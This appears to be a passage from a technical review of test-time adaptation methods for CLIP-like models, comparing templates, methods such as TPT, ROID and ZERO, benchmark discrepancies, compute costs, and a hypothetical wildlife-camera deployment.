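One well-chosen template can improve accuracy more than many general ones. Putting "a blurry satellite photo of" before the class name raised ViT-B/16's accuracy on EuroSAT from 41.5% to 53.7%, while the general set raised it to 48.2%. Choosing a template requires labelled images, and the gain needs to be checked on images that weren't used to make the choice.

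A language model can also write descriptions of each class, for example that most goldfish are a shiny gold or orange. When Döbler and colleagues averaged such descriptions with the general templates, ViT-B/16 did better than TPT on four of seven ImageNet test sets, while needing only one pass through the image encoder per image.

### Adding adaptation to a stronger baseline

Adaptation can still help after these improvements. Without computing gradients, Döbler and colleagues' VTE averages the embeddings of the most confident tenth of an image's 64 views and compares the result with text embeddings averaged over many prompts. With ViT-B/16, it was about five points more accurate on natural shifts than the same templates without the views. Adding the written descriptions raised average accuracy to 65.1%, still below that of unadapted SigLIP.

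Like other methods based on views, VTE can lower accuracy on satellite images. With ViT-L/14, it reduced EuroSAT accuracy from 60.7% to 53.6%. Using 32 views instead of the full 64 lowered average accuracy over 17 datasets by only 0.2 points, and using 16 still gave a gain of 0.6 points over the templates alone.

ROID updates the image encoder as test images arrive, giving more weight to confident and varied predictions. It repeatedly mixes the adapted parameters with the original ones to stop the model from drifting too far. A related method, CMF, uses a Kalman filter for this mixing, which is a standard way of combining uncertain estimates.

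These methods help most on corrupted images. On ImageNet-C, ROID gained 8.1 points with ViT-B/16, and CMF gained 8.0 with ViT-L/14, reaching 49.4%. Mint, from Bao and colleagues, gained 7.4 points with ViT-L/14, rising from 39.6% to 47.0%. The final scores aren't directly comparable, because CMF used several prompt templates and adapted to one corruption after another, while Mint adapted to each separately.

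Döbler and colleagues also sorted each test set by class, so the model received long runs of images from the same class. Here is the accuracy, in percent, of ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-C in both orders.

| Method | Classes mixed | Classes in long runs |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 26.2 | 26.2 |
| Tent | 24.6 | 6.1 |
| DeYO | 28.7 | 0.3 |
| SAR | 30.0 | 30.1 |
| ROID | 34.3 | 41.6 |

DeYO had the highest score on corrupted images in Huang and colleagues' tests, but its score fell almost to chance in a sorted stream. Neither Tent nor DeYO collapsed with ViT-L/14, so the result also depends on the encoder. ROID did better with sorting because it corrects its predictions for recent class frequencies, but this correction can make it miss rare classes.

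A Vision Transformer can be updated in batches of 64, as in these tests, even when images arrive one at a time. It can classify each image separately and add up the gradients before each update, which also takes less memory than processing all 64 together. ResNet versions of CLIP are a poor choice for these methods because many of the methods recalculate normalization statistics from test batches, which raised ResNet-50's average error from 50.2% to 74.1%.

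The gains shrink as the encoder improves. With the much larger ViT-H/14, CMF, the best method, lowered the average error by only about one point. Gains measured with ViT-B/16 therefore don't reliably predict gains with a larger model.

### Why published gains are hard to compare

Published gains can be misleading when papers copy baseline scores instead of rerunning the methods, but even the two benchmarks that rerun every method can report different results. On the fine-grained datasets with ViT-B/16, OnZeta averages 69.39% in Huang and colleagues' TTABC and 65.75% in Sheng and colleagues' TTA-VLM. Plain CLIP scores about 63.7% in both, so OnZeta's gain over CLIP is 5.6 points in TTABC and 2.0 in TTA-VLM.

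TTABC used several templates and averaged over stream orders, while TTA-VLM used one template and one order. This probably explains much of the difference, although other settings may have contributed. ECALP scored about the same in both (68.03% in TTABC and 67.95% in TTA-VLM), so its gain of about four points is more dependable.

The text also affects how TPS ranks. TPS averaged 63.01% on natural shifts in TTABC with class descriptions from GPT-4, but 61.77% in TTA-VLM with one template. It therefore finished behind ZERO (62.48%) in TTA-VLM instead of ahead of it.

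A method's settings can matter as much as the choice of method. Huang and colleagues tried six learning rates on ImageNet-A, the largest 500 times the smallest. Across these rates, accuracy varied by 5.3 points for TPT and 7.1 for TPS. TPT's variation was more than the 4.3 points it gained over plain CLIP at the usual rate. Even between one fifth of the usual rate and twice the usual rate, each method's accuracy varied by about three points.

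If a researcher picks the rate that scores best on the test set, a user without labels can't expect to match the reported figure. Picking the best of these six rates instead of the default would have raised TPT's score by about 0.7 points and TPS's by about 0.6. The gain could be larger if several settings were tuned on each dataset.

Some methods use different settings for different test sets. A-TPT, a variant of TPT, gives one of its loss terms a weight of 10 on natural shifts and 80 on fine-grained datasets. Someone whose data is both shifted and fine-grained, such as sketches of aircraft variants, would have to guess which weight to use.

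### How much newer methods improve on TPT

Sheng and colleagues conclude that newer methods bring only limited gains over TPT, which dates from 2022. For methods that adapt to one image at a time, the gain depends on the encoder. The table gives averages in percent, and its last column shows the best of the newer methods.

| Encoder | Test sets | Plain CLIP | TPT | Best newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
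| ResNet-50 | Fine-grained | 55.8 | 57.8 | 57.4 (C-TPT) |
| ResNet-50 | Natural shifts | 40.7 | 43.8 | 44.2 (ZERO) |
| ViT-B/16 | Fine-grained | 63.7 | 64.9 | 64.9 (MTA) |
| ViT-B/16 | Natural shifts | 57.2 | 60.8 | 62.5 (ZERO) |
| ViT-B/32 | Fine-grained | 59.9 | 60.4 | 61.1 (MTA) |
| ViT-B/32 | Natural shifts | 47.8 | 50.6 | 53.5 (ZERO) |

The conclusion holds well for ResNet-50 but less well for ViT-B/32, where ZERO's gain on natural shifts is twice TPT's. It also doesn't extend to methods that use earlier test images, such as ECALP, which is 3.1 points ahead of TPT on the fine-grained datasets with ViT-B/16.

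Accuracy wasn't always the main aim of the newer methods, though. C-TPT was designed to preserve calibration, R-TPT to resist deliberately altered images, and ZERO and MTA to avoid the computation that gradients require. ZERO is a clear improvement if it matches TPT's accuracy with a fraction of the memory. The benchmark also doesn't seem to favour its authors' own work, since four of the five also developed R-TPT, which trails TPT on the fine-grained datasets with all three encoders.

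Averages can be misleading when a few datasets account for most of the change, as ZERO's results on SigLIP show. ZERO raised SigLIP's natural-shift average by 5.1 points, from 67.34% to 72.44%, but lowered its fine-grained average by 2.5 points, from 73.89% to 71.41%. Most of the gain came from ImageNet-A, where accuracy rose by 16.8 points. The average gain on the other three natural-shift sets was 1.2 points. Nearly all of the fine-grained loss came from EuroSAT, where accuracy fell by 16.9 points, and Aircraft, where it fell by 6.6.

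TPT improved SigLIP much less, by 0.9 points on natural shifts and 0.2 on the fine-grained datasets. Sheng and colleagues didn't test online methods on SigLIP, so it is unclear whether ECALP or TDA would help it as much as they help CLIP.

### Models already tuned on labelled images

CoOp and MaPLe tune CLIP with labelled images before deployment. CoOp learns the vectors that surround the class name in the prompt, while MaPLe learns additional vectors for both encoders. Sheng and colleagues used versions trained on 16 ImageNet photographs per class and tested them on the fine-grained datasets.

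The gains from tuning and adaptation were not additive. With ResNet-50, TPT averaged 57.1% on top of CoOp and 57.8% on plain CLIP. With ViT-B/16, ECALP averaged 67.8% on top of MaPLe and 68.0% on plain CLIP. Four of the eight single-image methods, including ZERO and R-TPT, made MaPLe worse. Sheng and colleagues suggest that CoOp has already corrected the boundaries between classes, which would leave less for adaptation to correct, but they didn't test this.

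Combining TPT with CoOp works better when the test images show ImageNet's own classes. In Huang and colleagues' tests with ResNet-50, average accuracy under natural shifts was 42.7% with TPT, 42.5% with CoOp and 43.8% with both. On ImageNet-C with ViT-B/16, CoOp alone reached 28.7%, compared with 25.6% for TPT and 27.9% for TDA. Tuning on a few labelled images of the classes in use may therefore improve accuracy more than test-time adaptation does. Neither benchmark tests tuning on images from the deployment, which would be a more useful experiment.

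### Time and memory

Huang and colleagues measured 0.21 seconds per image for TPS, 0.35 for TPT and 21.01 for DiffTPT, which generates new pictures. Most gradient-free methods took 0.10 to 0.15 seconds. At these speeds, classifying a million images a day would take one or two graphics cards with a gradient-free method, about four with TPT and 243 with DiffTPT.

Peak memory ranged from 0.75 GiB for plain CLIP to 8.54 GiB for BATCLIP. The two benchmarks ran on different graphics cards, and their results often differed greatly. Sheng and colleagues' figures come from 1,000 images and 1,000 classes.

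| Method | Seconds per image, TTA-VLM | Memory, TTA-VLM (GB) | Memory, TTABC (GiB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 0.07 | 1.4 | 0.75 |
| TDA | 0.07 | 1.4 | 1.34 |
| ECALP | 0.08 | 1.4 | not reported |
| OnZeta | 0.07 | 31.1 | 1.31 |
| TPS | 0.06 | 1.5 | 0.94 |
| MTA | 0.12 | 1.5 | 1.65 |
| ZERO | 0.38 | 1.6 | 1.78 |
| TPT | 0.44 | 14.7 | 3.80 |
| DynaPrompt | 1.16 | 43.0 | not tested |

TPT's memory use depends on the number of classes, because it computes gradients through the text encoder for every class name. TTABC appears to have measured memory use on ImageNet-A, which has only 200 classes, and this may explain why its figure for TPT is so much lower. The reported figures for OnZeta's memory use differ by a factor of more than 20, which is harder to explain by how the method works.

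The times also partly reflect the quality of the code. TPS processes 64 views but appears slightly faster than plain CLIP, and ZERO takes three times as long as MTA with the same number of views. Even within TTABC, TPT's total time for ImageNet-A works out to 0.21 seconds per image instead of 0.35. Differences as large as the one between DiffTPT and TDA are reliable, but choosing between MTA and ZERO on speed requires timing both on the hardware that will run them.

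### Choosing by shift, stream and budget

This table is for users who have already tried better templates and the best encoder that fits their budget. "One pass" means roughly the compute needed to classify the image once.

| Main problem | How images arrive | Budget per image | Try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class names that fit the images badly | Unrelated images | One pass | Templates written for the task | Choosing one takes labelled images |
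| Small or oddly framed objects | Any | 16 to 64 views | VTE, MTA or ZERO | Large losses on satellite images |
| Specialised classes or a shared style | Steady stream, classes mixed | One pass | ECALP or TDA | Slow start and lasting wrong entries |
| Noise, blur or fog | Unrelated images | One pass | No adaptation | Accuracy may stay too low for use |
| Noise, blur or fog | Steady stream, classes mixed | Gradients | ROID, CMF or SAR, or Mint for very small batches | Errors that build up |
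| Noise, blur or fog | Long runs of one class | Gradients | ROID or CMF | Missing rare classes |
| Few classes in each batch | Batches that can wait | One pass | StatA or MOON | Missing rare classes |
| Many images from unknown classes | Any | One pass | No adaptation, with a separate detector | Detector errors |

Most of the evidence for these choices comes from CLIP ViT-B/16, so each is only a first candidate to test. If two problems occur together, the candidate must handle both. For example, a foggy camera that often photographs animals missing from the class list needs a detector for them as well as ROID, and the detector should use the unadapted model's predictions.

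### A worked deployment

Suppose a wildlife service uses CLIP ViT-B/16 to identify 40 species and needs at least 70% accuracy. (All figures in this example are invented.) The model scores 84% on 800 clear summer photographs. In winter the service labels 1,000 randomly chosen photographs with the same mix of species, and the model scores 62% on them. The loss is 22 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±4 points.

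The winter embeddings have lower total variance, and adding artificial fog to the summer photographs lowers accuracy by a similar amount, so fog is the likely cause. The service sets aside 600 of the labelled winter photographs for a final test and uses the other 400 to compare options. It keeps photographs from the same burst in the same group, because nearly identical pictures in both groups would make the final test too easy.

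On the 400 labelled photographs, using several templates raises accuracy from 62% to 64%, and also switching to ViT-L/14 raises it to 72%. Adaptation now has to beat the unadapted ViT-L/14. Because the photographs come in long runs of the same species, the service tries ROID and CMF. It runs both with their published settings on the full winter stream, in its original order, and scores them on the same 400 photographs. ROID does best, with 77%.

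Before looking at the other 600, the service writes down four conditions for accepting ROID:

1. The 95% interval for its gain over unadapted ViT-L/14 lies entirely above 1 point, the least that would justify the extra cost.
2. The interval for its accuracy lies entirely above 70%.
3. On the summer photographs, the interval for the change in accuracy lies entirely above −2 points.
4. On 60 extra photographs of rare species, it gets at most three fewer right than the unadapted model.

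On the 600 winter photographs, unadapted ViT-L/14 gets 432 right, or 72.0%. ROID corrects 48 of its mistakes and introduces 21, raising the total correct to 459, or 76.5% (interval 73.1% to 79.9%). The gain is 4.5 points (interval 1.8 to 7.2). On the summer photographs, ROID corrects 9 mistakes and introduces 12, a change of −0.4 points with an interval of about ±1.1. It gets 41 of the rare animals right, compared with 42 without adaptation. All four conditions hold, so the service accepts ROID.

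These intervals treat the photographs as independent, but one bad update can affect hundreds of later predictions. The service therefore repeats the run on several separate weeks of the stream and rejects ROID if accuracy collapses in any of them, even if the overall average is good. After launch, it keeps the unadapted model running alongside ROID and switches back to it if the two models suddenly disagree more often.

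If ROID had corrected 40 mistakes and introduced 29, the gain would have been 1.8 points with an interval of about ±2.7, and the service would have rejected it. That would leave unadapted ViT-L/14, but its interval runs from 68.4% to 75.6%, so it might not reach 70% either. Narrowing that interval to ±2 points would take about 1,900 labelled photographs in total, and until then a person should check the predictions.
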